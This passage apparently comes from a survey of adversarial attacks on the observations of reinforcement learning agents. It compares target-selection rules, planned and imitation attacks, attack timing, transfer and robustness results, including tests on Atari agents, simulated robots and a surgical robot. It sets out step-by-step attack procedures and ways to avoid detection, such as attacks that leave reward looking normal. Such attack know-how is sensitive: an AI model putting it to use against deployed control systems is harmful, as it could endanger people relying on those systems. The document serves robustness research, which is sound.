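If the result is positive, an agent that always takes its most likely action must have switched actions. In the example, the result is −0.97 for the first attack and 0.05 for the second. A positive result doesn't mean that the new action is harmful.

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much expected return the best possible attack can remove. The limit is proportional to the largest total variation distance that an attack can cause between the original and altered action distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the actions' probabilities. If an attacker can barely change the distribution, the loss must therefore be small. The theorem doesn't imply that a large change causes a large loss, so it is more useful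 to a defender than to an attacker.

The limit is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 19,800 times the product of the total variation distance and the largest possible reward. The return can't fall by more than 200 times that reward, so the theorem is useful only if the distance is below about 0.01.

In experiments, the attack that changes the action distribution most isn't always the most harmful. In the survival game Crafter, Wang and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 1.96 for DAPGD, which reduced the reward by 9.9%. An attack that added the same fixed pattern to every image produced a divergence of only 0.31 but reduced the reward by 29.7%. These are averages over five episodes per attack, so the exact ranking is uncertain. On Pong, the rankings by divergence and by harm agreed more closely, and the *CIVA* attack came first in both.

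## Whether the least likely action is the most harmful

Lin and colleagues targeted the agent's least likely action, assuming that a well-trained policy gives the lowest probability to the action that would lose the most reward. For that to hold, the least likely action must have the lowest Q-value, and the action with the lowest Q-value must lose the most reward, but either condition can fail.

### How training ranks the actions an agent avoids

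A DQN meets the first condition whenever its Q-values are accurate, because softmax preserves their order. Some algorithms for training policy networks nearly meet it by adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With fixed Q-values and a bonus of weight α, the best policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), which also ranks the actions by value.

Without such a bonus, the training objective doesn't determine how the policy ranks the inferior actions. An agent gets the most reward by always taking the best action, and a policy that does this gives every other action a probability of zero, whether that action would lose one point or end the game.

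In practice, training stops before the probabilities reach zero, and the ranking depends on how training went. On average, a basic policy-gradient algorithm changes each action's logit in proportion to

π(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s))

where V(s) is the average Q-value in that state, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A rare action therefore gets only a weak training signal, even if it is disastrous. Suppose two actions are both worth 10 less than the average. If the policy takes one of them 10% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time, training pushes the common one down a hundred times as hard. The algorithm also has to estimate these changes from the actions the agent actually tries, and it may hardly ever try the rare one. An action can therefore rank last because the agent abandoned it early in training, even if it is not the worst.

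The same formula partly supports the assumption. Training sharply lowers the probability of a harmful action that is still fairly likely, so the action is unlikely to stay among the most probable for long. But the ranking is least reliable among actions that are already rare, and the attack selects its target from these.

### The lowest-value action

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* targets a_w, the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state, instead of assuming that the least likely action is the most harmful. The attacker lowers J(s, a_w), the same loss as in the least-likely class method but with a_w as the target. The paper criticises Huang and colleagues' attack because lowering the probability of the best action doesn't necessarily raise the probability of the worst one.

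The paper describes its loss as optimal, but the proof shows only that lowering the loss raises the probability of a_w. The proof assumes that a_w is the most harmful action and that the agent's Q-values are close to optimal. The paper notes that the second assumption holds for Q-learning with a table of values as training time goes to infinity, but that nobody has proved it in general for neural networks.

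Against a double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated Q-values, the attack works as follows:

1. Convert the Q-values to probabilities with softmax and compute the gradient of the loss at the clean observation.
2. Scale the gradient to a length of one.
3. Draw several random step lengths and move the observation against the gradient by each of them.
4. For each resulting observation, find the action the agent would take and look up that action's Q-value in the true state.
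5. Show the agent the observation that leads to the lowest value.

The attacker computes only one gradient, so it searches along a single line. Checking the candidates lets the attacker use another harmful action if it cannot make the policy take a_w.

The paper tested the attack on two small control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in mountain car, it drives an underpowered car out of a valley. The attack reduced reward more than the three alternatives. Random noise with the same check on Q-values came second, ahead of both Huang and colleagues' attack and a version that followed the gradient for several steps without checking the result.

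The unchecked version is the closest of these to the iterative least-likely class method, because it takes repeated steps to make one action more likely. Random noise outperformed it, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the check. But observations in these tasks have only two or four numbers, so a random search can cover the possibilities well. Random search would probably do much worse against an Atari agent, which has 28,224 inputs.

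For continuous actions, the attack uses a critic, a network trained to estimate Q-values, and follows the gradient of the value it gives to the policy's action. One part of the published gradient measures how the observation affects the value by changing the action, and the other measures how the value changes with the state itself. An observation attack can't change the true state, so the second part can lead the attacker towards observations that look like bad situations but don't cause bad actions.

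### An example with four actions

An attacker can choose the wrong target action even with accurate Q-values. Suppose an agent always takes its most likely action, and an attacker can make it take any of the four actions below. Later attacks matter only after action C, which leads to a state where the attacker can force a return of −100. Rewards are not discounted, and C earns no immediate reward. The losses are relative to action A, which the agent would normally take.

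| Action | Probability | Q-value | Loss if the attack stops | Loss if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.12 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.06 | 4 | 1 | 105 |
| D | 0.02 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The least likely action, D, reduces the agent's return by only 0.2, and the lowest-value action, B, reduces it by 5. Action C reduces it by 105 if the attack continues, but neither the least-likely rule nor the lowest-value rule selects C, so neither is optimal in general. C's Q-value of 4 is correct, but it is the agent's expected return without further interference.

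The follow-up attack doesn't have to be reliable. If it succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent with a return of 4, choosing C reduces the return by 1 + 104q on average. This is more than the loss of 5 from choosing B whenever q is above about 4%.

More training would probably correct part of this ranking. The average Q-value under the policy is 4.34, so the policy-gradient formula gives a change of −0.52 for B's logit and +0.01 for D's. B would soon become the least likely action, and both rules would then choose it and still miss C.

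### What Sun and colleagues prove

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) say an attack has an "optimal formulation" if every solution to its objective is a most harmful attack, for any environment, policy and budget. They prove that maximising the probability of the worst action does not meet this standard. Their proof constructs environments where an attacker can solve that objective perfectly without doing the most harm.

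"Worst" is ambiguous, because a Q-value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. The proof covers two meanings, the first of which uses Q-values under the agent's current policy. For this meaning, the proof uses a task in which the agent chooses between two branches and then between two endings. Transitions are deterministic, rewards are not discounted, and the attacker can change the probabilities at each choice by a limited amount. The numbers below satisfy the proof's conditions with a limit of 0.2.

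| Branch | Probability | Endings and their probabilities | Value without attack | Value with the endings attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 10 (0.9) or −10 (0.1) | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Right | 0.4 | 7 (0.9) or 5 (0.1) | 6.8 | 6.4 |

Without an attack, the expected return is 7.52. The right branch is less likely and has the lower value, so both one-step rules push the agent to the right, which reduces the return to 5.44. Pushing it to the left instead reduces the return to 4.48, because the next attack does more damage on the left branch. The least-likely rule can therefore fail to choose the most harmful action even if the policy ranks every action correctly by value.

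The worst action can also be defined using Q-values under the worst possible policy. The counterexample for this definition is a single choice between three actions, with rewards such as 10, 5 and 0. An attacker who can move 0.1 of probability to the worst action can take it from either of the others. Taking it from the best action lowers the agent's expected reward by 1.0, while taking it from the middle one lowers it by only 0.5. Both attacks raise the worst action's probability equally, so the suboptimal attack satisfies the objective just as well as the optimal one. This particular problem disappears if the agent always takes its most likely action and the attacker makes the worst action the most likely.

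Sun and colleagues prove similar results for attacks that minimise the expected Q-value or maximise the change in the action distribution. They also construct a case in which no solution to Huang and colleagues' objective of suppressing the best action is optimal. These are all existence results, so they don't show how often the attacks fall short of the most harmful one in practice, or by how much.

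### The attacker's own decision problem

To account for later attacks, the attacker has to plan. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treat the attack as a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker is the agent:

- The state is the true state s of the environment.
- The attacker's action is the observation s̄ that it shows to the victim, which must lie within a distance ε of s.
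- The next state is s′ with probability Σ_a π(a|s̄) P(s′|s, a), where P describes how the environment responds to the victim's actions.
- The attacker's expected reward is −Σ_a π(a|s̄) r(s, a), the negative of the victim's.

Solving this problem gives the attack that reduces the victim's expected return the most. If χ is the attacker's strategy and the victim's policy is deterministic, the value to the attacker of showing s̄ is

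Q^χ(s, s̄) = −Q^{π∘χ}(s, π(s̄))

where π∘χ is the victim's policy under attack. At each step, the best attacker therefore does choose the lowest-value action it can cause, but it uses Q-values that assume the attack will continue. In the four-action example, C's value becomes −100 instead of 4. Russo and Proutiere describe earlier attacks as first-order approximations because they rely on the unattacked policy or its Q-values.

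These new Q-values depend on the attack that the attacker is trying to find, so it has to solve for all the steps together. An attacker that knows the policy, the environment's dynamics and the rewards can use standard planning methods. Russo and Proutiere call this the white-box case, although it requires knowing more than the victim's parameters. In their black-box case, the attacker observes states and rewards and learns the attack by trial and error.

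The first comparison of the attacks used a 6 by 6 grid, where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches one of two corners. The attacker could misreport the agent's position by one cell. The optimal attack prevented the agent from ever reaching a corner from 27 of the 34 possible starting cells. The lowest-value attack did so from 26 cells, and an attack modelled on Huang and colleagues' did so from 10. In this environment, planning gave the optimal attack almost no advantage over the lowest-value rule.

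The difference was larger in four control tasks. The table shows the percentage of discounted reward that each attack removed at ε = 0.05. DDPG is a training algorithm for continuous actions.

| Task | Victim | Lowest-value attack | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | DQN | 14.5 | 49.9 |
| Cart-pole | DQN | 6.3 | 16.5 |
| Mountain car, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Lunar lander, continuous actions | DDPG | −0.4 | 17.9 |

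The figure of −0.4 means that the agent did slightly better under attack. These results favour the trained attack because the attacker learned it on the same agent. On ordinary mountain car, the average loss over several agents was about 30%, even with a larger budget of 0.07.

Training the attacker is difficult with images because it has to choose a value for every pixel. Russo and Proutiere avoided this in Pong by describing each screen with four numbers for the positions of the ball and paddles. The attacker could change one of these numbers by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the attack brought the agent's score close to the lowest possible. This shortcut requires knowing which features of the screen matter.

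Sun and colleagues offer a more general way to reduce the problem, replacing the least-likely rule with a learned choice of target. A "director" learns which action to target, and an "actor" changes the observation to make the victim take that action. If the victim is deterministic, the director only has to choose from the game's list of actions. They prove that an optimal director gives an optimal attack if the actor solves its part exactly. Neither condition is guaranteed in practice, and their actor uses a single gradient-sign step.

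### Making the victim imitate a harmful policy

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the planning from the attack on the victim. The attacker first trains a "deceptive policy" π⁻ in the same environment with the reward reversed, so that it learns to collect as little reward as possible. At each step of the attack, the attacker then changes the observation to make the victim's action distribution resemble the deceptive policy's:

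minimise KL(π(·|s′) ‖ π⁻(·|s)), with s′ within ε of s

The main version of the attack uses projected gradient descent. The deceptive policy sees the true state, while the victim sees the altered observation.

Qiaoben and colleagues describe a grid with a reward of +1 in one cell and −1 in another. The victim's best route and the most harmful route pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction, so an attack that suppresses the victim's normal best action there also keeps it away from the −1. Targeting the least likely action at every step has the same defect, because the most harmful action in that cell is the one the victim already favours.

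They call the lowest-value rule "pessimistic" from the attacker's point of view, because it assumes that the victim will afterwards perform about as well as it does without an attack. Their own method makes the "optimistic" assumption that the victim will perform about as badly as the deceptive policy. This assumption can also be wrong. In the four-action example, a deceptive policy would choose C, but if the attacker's budget were too small to cause the next harmful action, the victim would lose only 1.

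Qiaoben and colleagues prove that their attack is stronger than a given alternative if the victim imitates the deceptive policy closely enough. The condition is very strict. With a discount factor of 0.99, a difference of 10 between the returns of the alternative attack and the deceptive policy, and a constant C of 1 in their formula, every action's probability would have to be within about 0.07% of its value under the deceptive policy. The derivation also appears to omit a square, and correcting it would make the condition even stricter. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

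The table gives average scores for DQN agents in four Atari games, over five episodes per test. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Game | No attack | Lowest-value, 1 step | Imitation, 1 step | Lowest-value, 10 steps | Imitation, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402.1 | 192.5 | 193.8 | 157.5 | 13.8 |
| Pong | 20.5 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 509.0 | 101.0 | 47.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
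| BeamRider | 2,251.5 | 134.2 | 308.0 | 149.6 | 6.6 |

Imitation is the stronger attack in every game with ten steps. With one step, the two attacks are almost equal in Qbert, and the lowest-value attack is clearly stronger in BeamRider. Imitation seems to require an attack algorithm that can reproduce the deceptive policy accurately.

The imitation attack's advantage over the lowest-value attack was much larger on simulated robots. A four-legged robot called Ant scored 5,861 points without an attack, 5,071 under the lowest-value attack and −841 under the imitation attack. An attack trained directly to minimise reward reduced the score to −493.

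### Harm other than lost reward

All these methods measure harm as lost reward, which can be the wrong measure for an agent that also has to stay safe. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) considers agents that maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. For example, a car might earn reward for reaching its destination quickly and incur a cost for collisions. The lowest-value action might then be to stop in a safe place, which loses reward without hurting anyone.

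An attacker can cause harm in this setting by increasing the reward. The best safe policy earns the most reward possible within the safety limit, so any policy that earns more must break the limit. Liu and colleagues use this to show that an attack that maximises reward will make such an agent unsafe if the perturbation budget is large enough to raise its reward above the safe optimum. Someone who monitored only the agent's reward would see no sign of the attack. Liu and colleagues also propose an attack that maximises the safety cost directly, using a critic that estimates future cost instead of reward.

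### The case for the simple rule

The least likely action is still an attractive target because it is easy to find. The attacker needs only the policy's output and the gradient for the current observation.

| Attack | Victim's parameters | Q-values | Environment access for training | Training before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely action | needed | not needed | not needed | none |
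| Lowest-value action | needed | needed | only if the agent has no critic | only if the agent has no critic |
| Russo and Proutiere, black-box | not needed | learned during training | needed | needed |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | needed | not needed | needed | needed |

Many agents don't supply the Q-values that the lowest-value rule requires. A2C, a common algorithm for training policy networks, learns a value for each state but not for each action, so the attacker would have to train a critic. Training a deceptive policy can take relatively few steps. Qiaoben and colleagues used one million per Atari game, compared with 10 million for the DQN victims and 40 million for the A2C ones. But the attacker still needs a copy of the environment or a way to practise in it, which may be hard to get for a physical robot.

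For a DQN, the least likely action is also the lowest-value action, so the Atari results above also support the simple rule. With ten steps, the lowest-value attack removed 98% of the score in Qbert, 93% in BeamRider and 81% in Space Invaders. Planning could add little damage in the first two games. The evidence is weaker for agents with a separate policy network, where the two actions can differ, because none of these experiments tests the least likely action separately as a target.

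The rule can also help an attacker who plans. Russo and Proutiere used the gradient towards the least likely action to suggest observations for their trained attack to try. They used this guidance only part of the time, and gave it more weight when the policy strongly favoured one action. They warned that following it without restriction would lead to a suboptimal attack. On mountain car, the agent's average reward was −103.4 without an attack and −163.2 under an attack trained with random exploration. Adding the guidance lowered the reward to −173.6, although the result depended heavily on the settings.

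## Loss of reward in games and simulated control

Experiments on games and robots measure an attack's effect over a whole episode, usually as the drop in return. Few of these attacks target the least likely action. Most only push the agent away from the action it prefers, and some choose a target another way.

### Small changes at every step

Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and with two algorithms that produce policy networks, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. Their one-step attack changed every observation to lower the probability of the agent's preferred action, without targeting a particular alternative.

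With a budget of 0.001, which is too small to represent in an 8-bit image, the attack cut the return by half or more in many cases. Each mistake lasts four frames because the agents repeat every chosen action for that long.

All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, but DQN agents lost the most reward, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Lin and colleagues also found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of their games, but not in Pong. Because A3C usually scores higher than DQN on Atari, they suggest that stronger agents may resist attacks better. Comparing two algorithms can't establish this, because they differ in more than the strength of their agents.

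Huang and colleagues also tested a version that limits the total change to the input instead of the change to each value. At ε = 0.001, the attacker can change the 28,224 input values by a total of about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. This version reduced reward the most for a given ε. In one Pong observation, the best change was to draw a false ball below the real one. Such a change is easier to see, so it suits an attacker who doesn't need to hide.

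### Perturbations computed on another policy

Huang and colleagues tested transferability in two ways. They first computed the perturbation on another policy trained for the same game with the same algorithm but different starting weights. They then computed it on a policy trained with a different algorithm. In both cases, the attacker needs access to the game to train a substitute.

The attack reduced the return most when the attacker had the victim's parameters, less when the attacker used another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when the algorithms differed. Even then, it significantly reduced the return in most games, particularly with larger perturbation budgets. Agents that learn the same game from different experience therefore share some weaknesses.

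The version that changes a few pixels by large amounts lost much less of its effectiveness in transfer. In most combinations of game and algorithm, it was almost as effective across algorithms as with full access to the victim. This may be because the false ball would probably mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball, whatever its weights, while the effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen depends more on how one particular network responds.

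### Attacking only at critical moments

An attack on every observation wastes effort. In Pong, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far from the agent's paddle, but it can lose the point when the ball is close. Lin and colleagues therefore treat timing as a separate decision. An episode of L steps allows 2ᴸ choices of when to attack, too many to search, so they use a simple rule. The attacker computes the gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities,

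c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

and attacks only when c(s) ≥ β, where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. A higher threshold means fewer attacks. For a DQN, π is the softmax of the Q-values at a temperature of 1.

The rule assumes that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly when all actions are about equally good, and strongly prefers one action when the choice matters. In one Pong episode, the gap was above the threshold at step 84, with the ball close to the paddle. The attack changed the move from up to down, and the agent missed the ball. At step 25, the gap was below the threshold, and an attack had no effect on the reward.

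When the timing rule selects a step, the attack uses Carlini and Wagner's optimiser to target the least likely action. The rule suits this target because c(s) compares the agent's preferred action with the one the attacker wants it to take.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on A3C and DQN agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They lowered the threshold until the timed attack did as much damage as an attack on every step. On average, this required attacking 25% of the steps. Fewer attacks make detection less likely and save computation.

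The probability gap c only roughly measures how much reward a mistake loses. Suppose a DQN gives three actions Q-values of 10, 10 and 0. The first two actions share almost all the probability, so c is 0.50. In another state, with Q-values of 10, 8 and 8, c is 0.68. With a threshold of 0.6, the attacker would skip the first state, where the worst action lowers the expected return by 10, and attack the second, where the worst action lowers it by 2. The difference between the highest and lowest Q-values would rank these states correctly, but many policy networks don't output Q-values.

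Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, instead timed their attacks using the agent's value function, which estimates future reward from the current state. They attacked an A3C agent in Pong with single gradient-sign steps at ε = 0.001, and only when the estimated value exceeded 1.4, to disrupt the agent when it was close to scoring. Like Huang and colleagues, they pushed the agent away from its preferred action without choosing a replacement.

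This attack changed about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Changing every tenth frame, about 125 in total, did much less damage, so the timing accounts for the difference. A high value means that reward is near, but the current action may no longer affect it. For example, if the ball has already passed the opponent, the agent wins the point whatever it does.

Kos and Song also saved computation while still perturbing every frame, by computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame, so in Pong a perturbation remains useful for at least several frames after the one it was made for.

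The least-likely rule can fail in Pong because the game offers six actions but only three effects: move up, move down or do nothing. A policy network need not give the same probability to two actions with the same effect. If its most likely action is one "up" and its least likely action is the other, an attack can make it choose the least likely action without changing the game. A DQN with accurate Q-values avoids this problem because it gives duplicate actions equal values.

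### Leading the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second attack, which they call the enchanting attack, tries to bring the agent to a chosen state after H steps. It requires a model that predicts future frames of the game from the current frames and a sequence of actions. The attacker trains this model without any information about the agent, then repeats the following procedure at each step:

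1. Draw 2,000 possible action sequences and predict the frame that each would lead to.
2. Keep the 400 sequences whose final frames are closest to the target, draw new sequences that resemble them, and repeat for several rounds.
3. Take the best sequence and change the observation so that the agent chooses its first action.
4. Wait for the environment to respond, then plan again from the new state.

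The attacker replans at each step, so it can recover if the agent doesn't take the intended action. The attack always targets a particular action, but it chooses that action for the states it leads to, and the agent's policy may give it a fairly high probability.

To create target states, Lin and colleagues saved the game at ten points in an episode, played H random actions from each, and recorded the resulting state. They counted an attack as successful if its final frame came within a fixed distance of the target frame. The success rate was above 70% in three of the five games when H was below 40. It was lower in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several randomly moving enemies made the predictions less accurate.

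These results show that the attacker has some control over where the agent goes, but they don't measure harm, because the target states were random rather than dangerous. Nearby targets may also be easy to reach by accident, since little on the screen changes in a few steps. Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unattacked agent would get as close.

### Comparing the choices of target

Sun and colleagues compared several attacks on the same agents with the same budgets. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes. "Suppress best" is Huang and colleagues' attack. "Lowest value" steers the agent towards actions with low Q-values, and "largest change" maximises the KL divergence between the clean and attacked action distributions. SA-RL trains an attacker to choose the change to every pixel. PA-AD, Sun and colleagues' own method, uses a director and an actor.

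| Game | Victim | ε | No attack | Suppress best | Lowest value | Largest change | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
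| Alien | DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |
| Breakout | A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | – | 304 | 353 | 44 |
| Seaquest | A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | – | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |
| Pong | A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | – | 18 | 20 | −13 |
| Alien | A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | – | 1,482 | 1,661 | 507 |
| Tutankham | A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | – | 196 | 260 | 71 |
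| RoadRunner | A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | – | 31,856 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

The lowest-value attack has no results for A2C because those agents have no Q-values. Against a DQN, the lowest-value action is also the least likely one, so the first seven rows are the table's closest test of the least-likely rule. Suppressing the best action did more damage than the lowest-value attack in six of the seven games. In Pong, it turned a 21-point win into a 10-point loss, while the agent under the lowest-value attack still won by 14.

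The tiny budgets may explain this. Suppressing the best action succeeds as soon as any other action overtakes it, while a push towards the worst action may be too weak to change the original choice, as happened with "plane" in the toy classifier. RoadRunner, the exception, fits this explanation. Under the lowest-value attack, its returns had a standard deviation of 12,331, more than twice their average of 5,765, so the attack seems to have ruined many episodes and had little effect on others. The lowest-value attack also did well in Qiaoben and colleagues' Atari tests, so which attack works better probably depends on the budget, the search method and the agent.

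PA-AD produced the lowest return in every row. Against a DQN, it targets one action with a single gradient-sign step, so its advantage doesn't come from a more thorough search for the perturbation. Targeting a particular action can therefore work very well even with a tiny budget, provided the attacker chooses an action that is both harmful and within reach. The director learns to choose such actions from the reward that follows each attempt.

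Against a policy that samples its actions, the director instead chooses a direction â in which to move the whole action distribution. The actor then looks for an observation s′ that maximises

‖π(·|s′) − π(·|s)‖ + λ · cos(π(·|s′) − π(·|s), â)

The first term rewards a large change and the second rewards a change in the chosen direction. Sun and colleagues set λ to 1.

SA-RL trained its attacker for as many steps as PA-AD but barely affected most of the agents. It was much more effective against simulated robots, whose observations contain far fewer numbers. The next table gives average returns over 50 episodes for agents trained with PPO, another algorithm for policy networks. Here the lowest-value attack trains its own critic. The budgets apply to sensor readings, so they can't be compared with the pixel budgets.

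| Robot | Input values | ε | No attack | Random noise | Largest change | Lowest value | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

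The lowest-value attack reduced reward more than the largest-change attack on all four robots, as it did in five of the seven Atari games with DQN agents. Both trained attackers reduced it further. SA-RL was the strongest attack on HalfCheetah, while PA-AD had its largest advantage on Ant, the robot with the most input values. An attacker can use SA-RL without the victim's parameters.

In *ACADIA*, Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues also used repeated gradient-sign steps, as the iterative least-likely class method does, to attack DQN agents in Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner and a PPO agent that controlled a walking robot. The attacks start with a small random step and then change the observation repeatedly, with momentum in some versions. The untargeted versions push the agent away from its preferred action, while the targeted ones push it toward an action drawn at random for each step.

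Random targets are suitable for testing whether the attacker can control the agent, but they are a poor way to reduce reward. Pong has six actions, so a random target matches the action the agent would have taken anyway one time in six on average. The study's speed results are more useful for an adapted least-likely method. Ali and colleagues report that their attacks were about nine times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's optimiser, with comparable success rates and rewards on undefended agents.

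### Agents with memory

The agents in these Atari experiments react to a few recent frames. DreamerV3, the agent attacked in *CIVA*, has a memory that weakens the effect of isolated changes, so Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps pushing in similar directions over time. It changes the image to lower the future reward that the agent's critic predicts, rather than to cause a particular action.

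The attacker first runs the agent without interference and computes perturbations for 600 frames. Each frame has 12,288 values, but most of the useful changes lie along a small number of shared patterns. The attacker extracts 32 of these patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in data. During the attack, it chooses only how strongly to apply each pattern, and it averages these strengths over time to reduce flicker.

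Wang and colleagues compared this attack with five others on a simulated walker, Pong and Crafter, at ε = 24/255, or 24 brightness levels. As they describe them, none of the attacks in the table targets a particular action.

| Attack | What it tries to do | Walker | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 952.3 | 21 | 10.1 |
| MAD | increase the KL divergence | 934.7 | 7 | 8.1 |
| UAP-RL | disrupt the policy with one fixed pattern | 730.9 | 18 | 7.1 |
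| PA-AD | reduce reward with a trained attacker | 786.8 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | lower Q-values while keeping images plausible | 795.1 | 16 | 8.1 |
| DAPGD | reduce the overlap of the distributions | 773.3 | 19 | 9.1 |
| CIVA | lower the critic's prediction | 704.0 | 3 | 7.1 |

CIVA reduced the return by 26% on the walker, 86% in Pong and 30% in Crafter, where it tied with the fixed pattern. The attack began at step 200 of 1,000, so its effect while active was larger than these percentages. If the walker earns reward at a steady rate, the attack removed about a third of its reward over the last 800 steps.

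DreamerV3 still won at Pong under every attack, although the budget was about 470 times the one Sun and colleagues' attack used to make a DQN lose every point. DreamerV3 may be much harder to attack, but the set-ups also differ in other ways. In particular, Wang and colleagues describe PA-AD as a trained attacker that outputs the perturbation itself. That is closer to SA-RL than to Sun and colleagues' method, in which the trained part chooses only the change in the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues' result may therefore understate what PA-AD can do.

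The small number of test episodes is also a concern. All the Pong averages are whole numbers, which would be unusual for five episodes with varying scores. The large gap between CIVA and most other attacks in Pong is more informative than small differences on the walker, but both experiments need repeating.

An experiment on the walker removed or replaced parts of the attack to measure their effect. Replacing the 32 patterns with random ones reduced the damage from 26.1% to 6.9%, and searching over all pixels without shared patterns reduced it to 12.6%. Removing the averaging over time left the damage almost unchanged at 26.8%. The damage therefore seems to depend mostly on the shared patterns, while the averaging seems mainly to make the attack less visible. Using the predicted reward for the next step instead of the critic's longer-term prediction cut the damage to 4.8%.

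It is less clear why lowering the critic's prediction should cause bad actions, since an agent can still act well when its critic correctly predicts a poor outcome. In DreamerV3, the critic and the policy use the same internal state, so a change that lowers the critic's prediction may also lead the policy to choose worse actions. The results support this explanation without proving it.

### Learned policies for robotic surgery

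Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tested attacks on a physical surgical robot instead of a simulated one. Its two tasks, both on artificial tissue, were to pick up a piece of foam representing dead tissue and to insert a suturing needle. The policies learned by imitating a human operator, so the study measured success rate instead of reward. The attacker knew the policy's weights and changed the video it received.

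The study tests disruption and steering separately. If a is the robot's normal action and a′ is its action under attack, the disruptive attack maximizes ‖a′ − a‖². The steering attack chooses an offset b, such as a bend of the wrist in one direction, and minimizes ‖a′ − (a + b)‖². Steering therefore targets a particular action near the robot's normal one rather than the least likely action.

Jin and colleagues tried three ways to produce the images. One adds the same pattern to every frame, and another runs projected gradient descent on each frame. The third trains a network to produce changes that resemble natural shifts in brightness or contrast, without a strict limit on how much each pixel changes. They tested these attacks on the policies ACT, Diffusion Policy and π₀, which builds on a vision-language model.

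Across 620 physical trials, which also covered transfer and defences, the reported average drop in success rate was 61%. The results for the individual attacks show that this figure is in percentage points, since success fell from about 72% without an attack to 11% under attack. Random noise had little effect. The disruptive versions of projected gradient descent and the trained network reduced success to zero for every policy on both tasks, although each combination had only ten trials.

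Steering worked much less well as a means of control. Projected gradient descent shifted the chosen joint's movement by −1.1% to 0.8% of its normal size, so the shift was sometimes in the wrong direction. Yet no policy completed more than two of ten attempts, which shows that an attack can ruin the task without producing its target action. The trained network gave more control, shifting the movement by 1.9% to 4.6% in the foam task and by 0.2% to 0.7% in suturing, where the tissue resisted the movement. Small shifts in the same direction can add up over many steps.

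Computing time also limits the attacks. Projected gradient descent took about 0.1 seconds per image against ACT but around five seconds against Diffusion Policy, while the trained network needed at most 0.02 seconds. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of disruptive attacks and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. Projected gradient descent visibly slowed the video, and the students noticed it after an average of 1.8 seconds. The averages were 5.2 seconds for the trained network and 6.3 seconds for the fixed pattern. By the time they reacted to the trained network's attack, the robot had moved an average of 43 millimetres off course.

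Transfer was also limited here. In the suturing task, a fixed pattern computed on ACT had little effect on π₀, but disruptive images from the trained network transferred between the two policies. Neither method transferred well from the foam task to suturing, which had different images and required different movements.

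## Robot policies built on vision-language models

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which build on networks trained to relate images to text. The telesurgery study attacked the continuous movements of one VLA model, π₀. Other VLA models choose each movement from a fixed list of tokens, much as a language model chooses words, so they have a least likely output, like image classifiers.

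### Movements as tokens

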